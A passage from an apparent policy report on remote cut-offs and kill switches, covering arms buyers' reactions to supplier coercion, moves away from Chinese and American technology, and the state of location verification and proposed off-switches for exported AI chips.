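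The prospect of losing later sales restrains sellers most, and buyers who had no part in a cut-off still pay attention to it. They learn most from how a supplier treats customers like themselves. SpaceX's block on Russian forces worried NATO governments little, since the Russians had smuggled their terminals. The American pause in aid and intelligence for Ukraine was more alarming because Ukraine was a partner. Margaret Kosal, a former US Defense Department official, told OPB (2025) that the sudden unease about the F-35 was a symptom of growing distrust of the United States within NATO.

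### What is independence worth?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how one cut-off can change another buyer's choice. Suppose an air force expects one serious dispute with its supplier's government during a fighter jet's service life. The air force thinks there is a 10% chance that this government is coercive, meaning that it would cut off a friendly customer in half of such disputes. A government that is not coercive would do so in 5% of them. The risk of a cut-off is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 9.5%.

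Suppose the supplier's government now cuts off a different friendly customer. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the chance that the government is coercive rises to 0.05 ÷ 0.095, or 53%. The air force's own risk of a cut-off rises to about 29%. If that dispute had passed without a cut-off, the risk would have fallen only to 7.5%. On these numbers, four disputes without a cut-off are needed to undo the effect of one cut-off.

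To put a price on the risk of a cut-off, suppose a foreign jet costs 60 and is worth 100 to the air force over its life, while a less capable jet that no foreign government can cut off is worth 80. If *p* is the probability of a cut-off and *H* is the harm it would do, the two jets are equally good buys when the less capable one costs 60 − (100 − 80) + *p* × *H*, or 40 + *p* × *H*.

| Risk of a cut-off | Break-even price if a cut-off does harm of 100 | Break-even price if it does harm of 50 |
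|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 42.5 |
| 10% | 50 | 45 |
| 20% | 60 | 50 |
| 30% | 70 | 55 |

At the original risk, with harm of 100, the air force would choose the independent jet only if it were about a sixth cheaper than the better one. After the cut-off, it would pay up to 69 for the independent jet, 15% more than the better jet costs. But if spare parts or a second supplier could halve the harm, it would still choose the independent jet only if it were cheaper. The calculation also leaves out the cost of switching, which gives a buyer a reason to keep an aircraft once it has trained pilots and built hangars for it.

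### Fighters reconsidered, kept and cancelled

Canada has gone furthest in reconsidering an existing F-35 order. It agreed in January 2023 to buy 88 jets, and Prime Minister Mark Carney put the purchase under review while President Trump was threatening Canada's sovereignty and imposing tariffs. By October 2026 Ottawa had committed to only 16 and had set no deadline for deciding on the rest, according to Buckby's *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S* (2026) reports that the first two arrived that month.

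Carney has presented this as part of a broader shift. "We should no longer send three-quarters of our defense capital spending to America," he said in June. The Pentagon responded in a November fact sheet, accusing Canada of putting domestic economic interests ahead of military effectiveness and warning that a mixed fleet could worsen Canada's shortage of personnel (ABC News' *Pentagon sharply rebukes Canada over defense spending and the F-35 fighter* (2026)). Canada has considered the Swedish Gripen as an alternative. That would reduce its dependence on the United States but not end it, because the current Gripen uses an American engine made by GE, and Washington can block the engine's export, as it did with the engines for China's C919.

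Spain dropped plans to buy the F-35 in August 2025 in favour of European aircraft. It had not signed a contract, so it had less to lose by withdrawing than Canada would, although Johnson describes the decision as cancelling a purchase. He links the wider European reassessment of the F-35 to fears of losing access to software, upgrades and parts, and also to rising costs and a wish to support European industry.

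Switzerland is also buying fewer F-35s, but because of the price. It had agreed to buy 36 for about 6.035 billion francs and now expects to buy about 30, because the price rose and a parliamentary committee found that the fixed price the government had relied on never existed (Larson (2026), in *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter*). In September 2026 parliament approved another 394 million francs for at least 30 jets. A proposal to pay for all 36 failed by 102 votes to 89, according to La Télé's *Le Parlement approuve 394 millions supplémentaires pour les F-35* (2026). The programme's cost per jet has therefore risen 28%, from about 168 million francs to 214 million, partly because fixed costs are spread over fewer jets. Switzerland has stayed in the programme even though the price rise gave it a reason to leave.

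Denmark is the strongest evidence that buyers can resent a supplier and still keep buying from it. In March 2025, when Trump was demanding Greenland, which belongs to the Danish kingdom, the chair of the Danish parliament's defence committee, Rasmus Jarlov, said publicly that he regretted his part in choosing the F-35. Aviation Week's *Denmark Finalizes 2nd F-35 Order Despite Production Fire, Trump Threats* reports that Denmark nevertheless finalised an order for 16 more. In July 2026 it confirmed that it would also buy American P-8 maritime patrol aircraft (Greet (2026), in *Denmark Confirms Plan to Purchase P-8 Poseidon Maritime Patrol Aircraft*). Britain and Belgium also added to their F-35 orders in 2025. Portugal's defence minister questioned the F-35 in March 2025, but the jet was still competing against European rivals there 19 months later, according to Newdick (2026), in *U.S. Makes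 F-35 Push As Portugal Weighs F-16 Replacement*.

Order totals suggest that more buyers are staying with American suppliers than leaving. Twelve European countries had 466 F-35s on order or preselected at the end of 2025, including 39 added that year (Military Times' *European NATO nations reduce reliance on US arms imports*). American companies had 936 combat aircraft on order worldwide, compared with at least 180 for France, according to Defense News (2026). Most of that backlog predates the dispute, so the 39 new jets better indicate how buyers felt in 2025.

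*Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), a fact sheet from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, puts the American share of European NATO members' arms imports at 58% in 2021–25. SIPRI's figure for 2020–24 was 64%. SIPRI counts deliveries, and most of those weapons were ordered years earlier, so the fall is not evidence that buyers were responding to the kill-switch rumour.

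### What Europe is spending to avoid Starlink

Europe's main alternative to Starlink is IRIS², a satellite network that the EU is building for governments, armed forces and emergency services. When the EU signed the first contract in December 2024, it planned 290 satellites at a cost of €10.55 billion. By August 2026 it planned 348 and the cost had passed €15.6 billion, of which €11.6 billion is public money (European Spaceflight's *IRIS2 Gets Green Light With More Money and More Satellites* (2026)). The first launches are due in 2029. Starlink already has more than 10,000 active satellites (Stanciuc's *Europe's IRIS² Starlink rival moves to deployment* (2026)).

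Only part of this spending is a response to events in Ukraine. The European Commission proposed the network in February 2022, before Starlink was operating there. The increase since 2024 is better evidence of a response, because EU Space's *OBSERVER* (2026) gives defence and security as the main reasons for it, and 66 of the satellites are for defence, security and emergency services. Hungary, Poland and Spain have also promised between €2.8 billion and €3.2 billion of national funding. Poland is investing in this alternative while paying for much of Ukraine's Starlink service.

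Germany plans a separate military network of 600 satellites, Satcom BW 4, according to Telecompaper's *German armed forces plan satellite constellation in low Earth orbit*. heise's *SATCOMBw* put the contract at €8–10 billion, and the later German news item *Bericht* (2026) put the programme at €15 billion. The higher figure includes VAT and ten years of operating costs, so the price has not necessarily risen.

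OneWeb, owned by the French company Eutelsat, is the only European network of this kind already in orbit. Its revenue grew by 69.5% to €297 million in the year to June 2026 (Forrester (2026), in *Eutelsat*), though growth slowed to 30.1% in the following quarter, according to Eutelsat. The French armed forces have signed an eight-year contract worth up to €350 million, of which only €138 million is firmly committed (Telecompaper's *Eutelsat announces defence contract in France worth up to EUR 350 mln*). These are substantial gains for OneWeb, but Ukraine, the customer with the most reason to leave Starlink, has hardly switched. Eutelsat's chief executive told Reuters in April 2025 that fewer than a thousand of its terminals were in use there, against tens of thousands of Starlink's.

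### Restrictions on Chinese equipment

Governments have done more than buyers to force a move away from Chinese equipment. Phone companies mostly wanted to keep Huawei's equipment because it was cheap, good and already on their masts. In July 2020 Britain banned its phone companies from buying Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The government expected the decision to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. The United States offered to pay small operators to replace Chinese equipment, but Congress provided only $1.9 billion of the nearly $5 billion they needed and took until December 2024 to approve the rest.

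Other countries have moved more slowly. In June 2023 the European Commission counted ten member states that had restricted or excluded suppliers it considered high-risk. Germany was among the most dependent countries. Chinese companies supplied 59% of its 5G radio equipment in 2022, according to the Danish consultancy Strand Consult. In 2024 its operators agreed with the government to remove Huawei and ZTE from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. Outside the core, they have until the end of 2029 to replace the Chinese management system and may keep the antennas. Replacing the management system costs much less than replacing the hardware, and it reduces the risk of remote disabling provided that the new software can control Chinese radios without Chinese help.

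Lithuania took a similar approach to solar power. In November 2024 it passed a law that denies suppliers from countries it considers hostile, including China, remote access to solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts, a threshold that excludes most household systems. Owners may keep a Chinese inverter if its maker cannot access it remotely.

Household buyers have little reason to guard against a remote shutoff on their own. If a vendor switched off a million inverters, the blackout would harm the whole country, and each owner would bear only a tiny share of that harm. In the earlier calculation, *H* is large for the country but small for the household, so the household buys the cheapest inverter that works. Chinese suppliers have kept their lead. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that Huawei and Sungrow made more than half of the inverters shipped worldwide in 2024.

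The United States has the strictest rule on vehicles. In January 2025 it banned the sale of passenger cars with Chinese or Russian connectivity software from model year 2027, and with the corresponding hardware from model year 2030. It had few Chinese cars to replace, so the ban caused little disruption. Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, already had Chinese buses in service. It kept them and promised tougher security requirements in future purchases.

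### Leaving American software

A small number of public bodies have begun to leave Microsoft's office software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes to open-source software by October 2025. In December it said that nearly 80% of its workplaces outside the tax administration had replaced Microsoft Office with LibreOffice. It expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against a one-off switching cost of €9 million. The International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, a German open-source package, after its prosecutor lost his email account. That incident did not prompt Schleswig-Holstein's plan, which the state had announced long before, in April 2024, partly to save money.

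Buyers can replace email and word processing relatively easily, but cloud computing, in which they rent servers and run their own programs on them, is much harder to leave. Synergy Research Group, a market research company, estimated in July 2025 that European providers held about 15% of their home market, down from 29% in 2017, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70%. Buyers who finish leaving a vendor may still go back. Munich spent a decade moving some 15,000 computers to Linux, but in 2017 its council voted to return to Windows after staff complained and the city's politics changed.

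Estimates of how much American companies lost to earlier distrust are weak. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting data from American technology companies. That August, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, predicted that American cloud providers would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. He based the lower figure largely on an industry survey in which 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. For the higher figure, he assumed that American providers would lose 20% of the foreign market. James Staten, an analyst at Forrester Research, then suggested that the wider industry could lose up to $180 billion, but Forrester cut its estimate to $47 billion in 2015.

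Nobody measured the loss, because that would require knowing what customers would have bought without Snowden's disclosures. Amazon's cloud revenue roughly quadrupled between 2013 and 2016, from $3.1 billion to $12.2 billion. It might have grown faster without the disclosures, but customers did not leave en masse. The evidence is stronger for individual losses, though these also had several causes. Cisco reported in November 2013 that its orders had fallen by 18% in China and 25% in Brazil, and its chief executive said the disclosures had played some part in China. A month later, Brazil chose Sweden's Gripen fighter over Boeing's F/A-18 in a $4.5 billion deal. A Brazilian official told Reuters that US spying had ruined Boeing's chances, while the government publicly cited price, performance and Sweden's willingness to share technology.

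### Remedies short of leaving

| Remedy | What it can do | Who has it | Tested in a real cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-code access | Reveal flaws and hidden functions in the code inspected | Britain, for Huawei | No |
| Local control of keys | Stop the vendor from reading stored data | Many cloud customers | No |
| Spare stocks | Buy time | Huawei, Russian phone operators | Yes, with partial success |
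| Offline operation | Block commands from the vendor | Israel, for its F-35s | Not by a hostile government |
| Contract terms | Deter a cut-off or provide compensation | Most large buyers, in some form | Yes, with mixed results |

Buyers who fear a hidden switch can ask for access to the source code, but sellers resist giving it and buyers often find it insufficient. Britain threatened in 2006 to leave the F-35 programme unless it could operate the jet independently, which it said required access to the software. Three years later an American programme official told Reuters that no partner would get the code. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened a centre in Zurich in 2018 where governments could inspect its code. The United States still banned sales of its software in 2024, citing the Russian government's power over the company.

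Local control of encryption keys is easier to get. If a cloud customer keeps its keys outside the provider's reach, the provider can hand over only encrypted files. This protects against spying but not against a shutdown, because the servers and software still belong to the provider. France has gone further by supporting French-controlled companies that run Microsoft's and Google's cloud software in their own data centres. If Washington barred Microsoft and Google from supporting these clouds, they could probably keep running for a time, but they would stop receiving security updates.

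Huawei is the largest known case of a buyer stockpiling against a supply cutoff. As American restrictions tightened, its inventories rose 73% during 2019, to 167 billion yuan (about $24 billion). In September 2020 new American rules stopped its main chip manufacturer, TSMC, from supplying it. The stockpile helped Huawei keep delivering base stations, but its phone sales collapsed and its total revenue fell by 29% in 2021. It introduced a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor in 2023. The stockpile therefore helped cover part of the three years Huawei took to find a substitute, but it tied up a great deal of money in advance.

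Buyers can run equipment offline, which removes the vendor's easiest way to reach it. Germany's armed forces have ordered a version of Google's cloud that runs without any connection to Google or the internet. Neither that system nor Israel's special arrangement for its F-35s has had to keep working against the supplier's wishes. An offline system also misses urgent fixes unless someone physically brings them in, so it is more vulnerable to attackers other than the vendor.

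Buyers most commonly seek protection through contract terms, whose value depends on who would enforce them. In April 2025, Microsoft promised European governments that it would keep a backup of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use it if Microsoft had to suspend service. Nobody has tested whether those partners could run a service of that size from the code alone. Nayara's lawsuit in India helped it recover its Microsoft services, but Turkey had no comparable court for its F-35 dispute and says it is still owed the $1.4 billion it paid.

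## What can be located or switched off in AI chips today?

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, can work out roughly where some of them are if their operators run its monitoring software. Neither Nvidia nor the US government has a publicly known way to switch one off remotely. Congress may soon require location checks on exported AI chips, but the circuits that could stop a chip exist only as designs.

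| Control | Status in early December 2026 | Could it stop a chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence | In use on more than 100,000 chips | No |
| Trackers that US authorities hid in some shipments | Reported by sources | No |
| Fleet Intelligence for AI cloud companies outside the US | Required by Nvidia, not by law | No |
| Location checks under the Chip Security Act | Before Congress | No |
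| A licence that a chip needs before it can run | A congressman plans a bill | Yes |
| Off-switch circuits inside the chip | Research designs | Yes |

### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool for companies that run large numbers of its GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). The operator installs an agent, a small program that runs on the server. The agent reads data such as the chips' temperature, power use and errors, and sends it to an online service that Nvidia hosts. Operators have their own reason to use the tool, since it helps them find chips that are overheating or about to fail.

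The service uses attestation to check that a chip is genuine. Each recent Nvidia data-centre GPU holds a secret key. The service sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the service checks the signature against Nvidia's records. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old signature. The chip can also report which firmware (its built-in software) it is running.

The service estimates the chip's location from this data and the server's response time, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The estimate is probably precise enough to distinguish between countries, but not between neighboring buildings.

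Nvidia describes the telemetry as read-only, so the agent can report on a chip but cannot change its settings or stop it. When it announced the tool, the company said its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways in). It also said it would publish the agent's source code so that customers could check what it did. Customers cannot check the firmware as easily, because Nvidia keeps much of that code secret. Nobody has published evidence that contradicts Nvidia's statement about its GPUs.

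Fleet Intelligence is fail-open. If the operator deletes the agent or disconnects the server, the service stops receiving data from the chip, but the chip keeps working.

### From option to requirement

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS, the US export-control agency, audits them. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

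The requirement is Nvidia's own policy, so Nvidia's leverage over a neocloud that refuses is commercial. Nvidia can withhold new chips, technical support or partner status. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia already had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The threat of losing these benefits gives a neocloud that plans to buy more chips a strong reason to comply, but it has little effect on a smuggler who buys once through a front company.

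Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers may have taken 140,000 chips to China in 2024, the middle of a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The two groups of chips probably hardly overlap, because operators who agree to monitoring are mostly those with nothing to hide, and a chip that reached China before November is unlikely ever to report to Nvidia.

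A chip's location also doesn't show Nvidia who is using it. A Chinese company, for example, can rent chips lawfully located in a Malaysian data centre. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a separate rule on this kind of remote access. Nvidia says it is applying that rule worldwide.

### What a signal delay can prove

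GPS is a poor way to locate an AI chip, because its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the alternative favoured by Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A "landmark" server at a known place pings the chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

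Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling in each direction. The chip is therefore no more than 5 × 200 = 1,000 km away. The general rule is:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip is supposed to be in Singapore and a landmark server there gets its reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km from the server. It cannot be in China, because Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

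Cables take detours, and routers and the server itself add delay, so the test always makes a chip look farther away than it is. If a chip in the same city takes 30 milliseconds to reply, the test shows only that it is within 3,000 km. A slow reply is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of smuggling. A fast reply is much stronger evidence that the chip is nearby, because a smuggler can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light.

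A careful regulator would also allow for faster routes than fibre. Radio signals, and the laser links between some satellites, travel at close to 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, a 10-millisecond reply puts the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore, which still rules out China. A 20-millisecond reply would not rule it out, because the limit rises from 2,000 km over fibre to 3,000 km, and Shenzhen is within that range.

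Location checks need to be more precise near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that a chip was not across the border. CAIS Action Fund, a group campaigning for mandatory location checks, says the checks can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). That precision would require the whole exchange to take 0.8 milliseconds or less, which is possible only with a nearby landmark server and a very direct connection. Even an 80 km radius around Singapore would include the data centres across the border in Johor, Malaysia.

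### The limits of location checks

In September 2026, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared the options in *Tracking AI Chips* on whether their results can be verified, how accurate and secure they are, and how easily they can be repeated. CSET judged pings, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads, to be the most robust and feasible approach. Pings did better than inventory software or inspections by video or mail, and in the long run they cost less than visiting every site.

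CSET concluded that location checks would have a feasible but "non-trivial" cost, give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it also found "significant shortcomings" that limit the checks' effectiveness and net value, and thought these had received too little attention. BIS can use a location check to decide where to send an inspector, but the check can't recover the chip or stop anyone from using it.

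Two of CSET's recommendations point to weaknesses in Nvidia's current setup. CSET wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales. Smugglers often buy through shell companies in countries that the controls do not cover, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, so the first delivery can look lawful. CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia hosts Fleet Intelligence itself and earns money from every chip it sells, including those later smuggled.

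A determined smuggler can also fake a chip's location by stealing its key. A ping measures the distance to whatever device responds with the right key, and Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract that key. A computer in Malaysia could then respond for a chip in Shenzhen and pass every timing check. They propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in the hardware instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

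Extracting a key from a modern chip is difficult, but switching off the chip's reports is much easier. What happens after the reports stop depends on whether anyone treats their absence as suspicious, which is a legal question more than an engineering one.

### Trackers hidden in the boxes

US authorities have also tracked some shipments without using the chips themselves. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* carries a 2025 report, based on two people with direct knowledge, that authorities hid tracking devices in certain shipments they were already investigating. The trackers were typically in the packaging, and in some cases reportedly inside the servers. The report belongs in the second grade of evidence.

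A hidden tracker does not depend on the vendor and works even if the chip is never switched on. But it tracks only the box or server it is hidden in, and a smuggler who finds it can throw it away. It suits an investigator building a case against a few suspects, whereas location software is meant to check thousands of chips repeatedly.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

No US law yet requires location verification for exported AI chips, but the Chip Security Act would. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill on 8 May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced it in the House a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

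The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had a different user or had been tampered with. The bill had no clause on kill switches, but it required Commerce to study within a year how to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If Commerce then judged any such mechanism appropriate, it would have to mandate its use within two more years. Commerce could therefore have required remote disabling without another vote in Congress.

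The clause on kill switches is in a draft replacement dated 15 July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Under that clause, nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms "that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The draft also appears to delete the study of how to modify illicit chips. It would let exporters rely on site audits or certificates from American companies instead of pings, and would not require anyone to build location hardware into the chip.

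The Act's clause on kill switches is a rule of construction, which tells courts and officials how to read a law. This is weaker than a ban, although CAIS Action Fund says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Nvidia could still add one voluntarily, and Commerce could try to require one under other export-control powers. A lawyer could even argue that the Act itself allows Commerce to require a kill switch, even though it does not direct Commerce to do so.

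The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)), by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The revised bill still says that the mechanisms it requires must not affect how chips function, according to *Action Alert* (2026) by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill.

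The committee also changed what exporters would have to report. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the new wording, which would require companies to tell BIS whenever their checks "fail to confirm" that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The original bill required a report only if a company obtained credible evidence of a problem. Under the new rule, companies would have to report a chip that stops responding even without such evidence, which addresses the simplest way of evading Fleet Intelligence.

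Rehman, who writes as a layperson, makes two criticisms that the bill's text supports. First, companies that choose audits need only hold "periodic" ones, so an operator hiding something may know when inspectors are coming. Second, the deadlines have grown longer. If the bill became law this December, Commerce would have until December 2027 to require the first location checks, and any improved mechanisms might not be mandatory until about the end of 2030.

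The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates federal spending of $12 million up to 2031, so cost to the government is not much of an obstacle. Companies would do most of the work of installing and running the checks.

The industry's main objection is that the technology is unproven. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster, who cosponsors the bill, is the only source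 for the conversation. But Nvidia's decision less than three weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account easy to believe, at least for chips whose operators cooperate.

### The bill's place in the defence package

The sponsors are trying to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. A version dated 28 June 2026 calls for a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern (House Rules Committee, 2026). In mid-July, several sources said that Senate leaders would include the Act in their version of the defence bill, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools and a third bill on chip sales to China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026). China promptly denounced the move (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its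 own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026).

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). His committee handles export controls, so his support improves the Act's chances. But lawmakers were still arguing over what the package should contain, so the final wording of the Act, including its clause on kill switches, was unsettled.

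### Designs that would stop a chip

In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster was preparing a bill to track chips and to stop them from booting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act adopted only the tracking. Foster now says he will introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and would have to pass a check before it could connect.

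Nvidia already sells software with a similar control. Its program for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines has to obtain a licence from a server, and slows down without one. The customer can avoid this control by not using the program, so a check meant to stop every use of a chip would have to be in the firmware or the circuits.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed hardware controls and rates each as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Ansari rates on-chip metering, which counts a chip's calculations and could halt it at a limit, as "requires R&D" because it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari also places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms.

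One design, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads off-switches across the chip. Each of up to 10,000 small security blocks holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip calculates. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, and whoever controls the licences signs that number with a private key. The block checks the signature against a public key stored permanently in the chip. Without a valid signature, the allowance runs out and the block cuts off logic that the chip needs. Each block would take fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100.

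The licence must be renewed, so disconnecting the chip from the internet doesn't get around it. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks instead of one, but each block is physically exposed on the surface of the chip.

A second design, FlexHEG, puts the control in a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would watch every instruction and all the data entering or leaving the AI chip. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but one successful attack defeats it. Nobody has published how much the design would slow the chip down.

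The cheapest option is to adapt the H100's existing counters, which record calculations, memory use and power. Engineers could add a limit set by a licence. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a hostile owner, because the counters are accessible to firmware and were designed for finding bugs. It would work better on chips owned by a cooperative cloud company.

Regulators might also throttle a chip instead of stopping it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested in 2024 that regulators could eventually lock down chips in forbidden places remotely or limit some of their capabilities. In its one well-known attempt to limit what its chips could be used for, Nvidia launched a graphics card in February 2021 that halved its speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Weeks later the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and by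 May 2022 miners had software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards. The limit relied on firmware and drivers, and the miners trying to get around it had ordinary resources.

*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an article in Semiconductor Engineering, counts geofencing among the "relatively mature" methods available for chips. That description is fair for systems that raise an alarm when a chip seems to have moved, but much too optimistic for chips that refuse to work in the wrong country, which would need both a trustworthy location and an off-switch that their owners cannot remove.

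Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026, the controls would be in widespread use between late 2031 and 2034. Chips already sold would not have them. Ansari also argues that the aim should be chips that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than chips that nobody can tamper with. That works only where an inspector can examine the chip in person, which rules out a hidden data centre in a hostile country.

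### China's summons over the H20

In July 2025 China accused Nvidia of selling chips that could be tracked or shut down remotely. On 31 July the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

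The same day, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a built-in switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He accepted software that the owner chooses to run, writing that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors" (quoted by CAIS Action Fund).

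China published no technical evidence, so the claim about the H20 belongs in the lowest grade, alleged or denied. Part of the regulator's argument was reasonable, because lawmakers had proposed tracking, the Senate bill did ask for a study of ways to modify illicit chips, and Foster had talked about chips that would not boot. But these were plans for future chips, not evidence that the H20 had any such function. The House draft with the kill-switch clause predates the summons by 16 days, so the clause was not a response to it.

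The summons accounts for only part of the commercial damage to Nvidia. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025. That month the US government began to require a licence for the chip, which stopped sales to China and led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and purchase commitments. The halt in sales and the write-off both came before the summons, and export controls alone explain them.

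In mid-July the US government said it would license H20 sales to China, and in August it began doing so in return for 15% of the revenue. But Bloomberg reported that the Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia told some suppliers to stop producing it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter from August to October. US controls were looser by then than in the spring, so they can't explain most of this second loss. Nvidia's finance chief said large orders never came because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

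It is unclear how much of China's pressure came from fear of a kill switch. Beijing also wanted to build up domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, and the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were offended when the US commerce secretary said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The newspaper also reported that in September the internet regulator told large Chinese companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, which the summons had not covered. This suggests Nvidia would have lost many of these sales to industrial policy anyway. Talk in Washington of tracking and disabling chips gave Beijing a public reason for its pressure, although no such function was known to exist at the time.

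## Which lessons from earlier equipment carry over to AI chips?

No earlier product is a close match for an AI chip. Like a tractor, a chip can work without contacting its maker, so a command to stop may never reach it. Like a Starlink terminal, the same chip can serve both soldiers and civilians. The most worrying unlawful owners are large companies and states, which have far more engineers than the Melitopol looters had. The earlier cases are therefore a good guide to how governments use control over a supplier, but not to how quickly a chip would stop working.

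### The main cases compared

| Case | Who held the control | Who ordered its use | Purpose | Time to effect | Adaptation | Harm to others | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looted televisions, 2021 | Samsung | Samsung | Deter theft | When a set went online | Keep the set offline | None reported | Admitted |
| Melitopol harvesters, 2022 | Deere and its dealer | Probably the dealer | Stop thieves | Unknown | Hired consultants, result unknown | None reported | Reported |
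| KA-SAT modems, 2022 | Viasat and Skylogic | An intruder, reportedly Russian | Disrupt Ukrainian communications | About 45 minutes for most modems | New modems, other links | Users across Europe, wind farms | Outage admitted by Viasat, culprit disputed |
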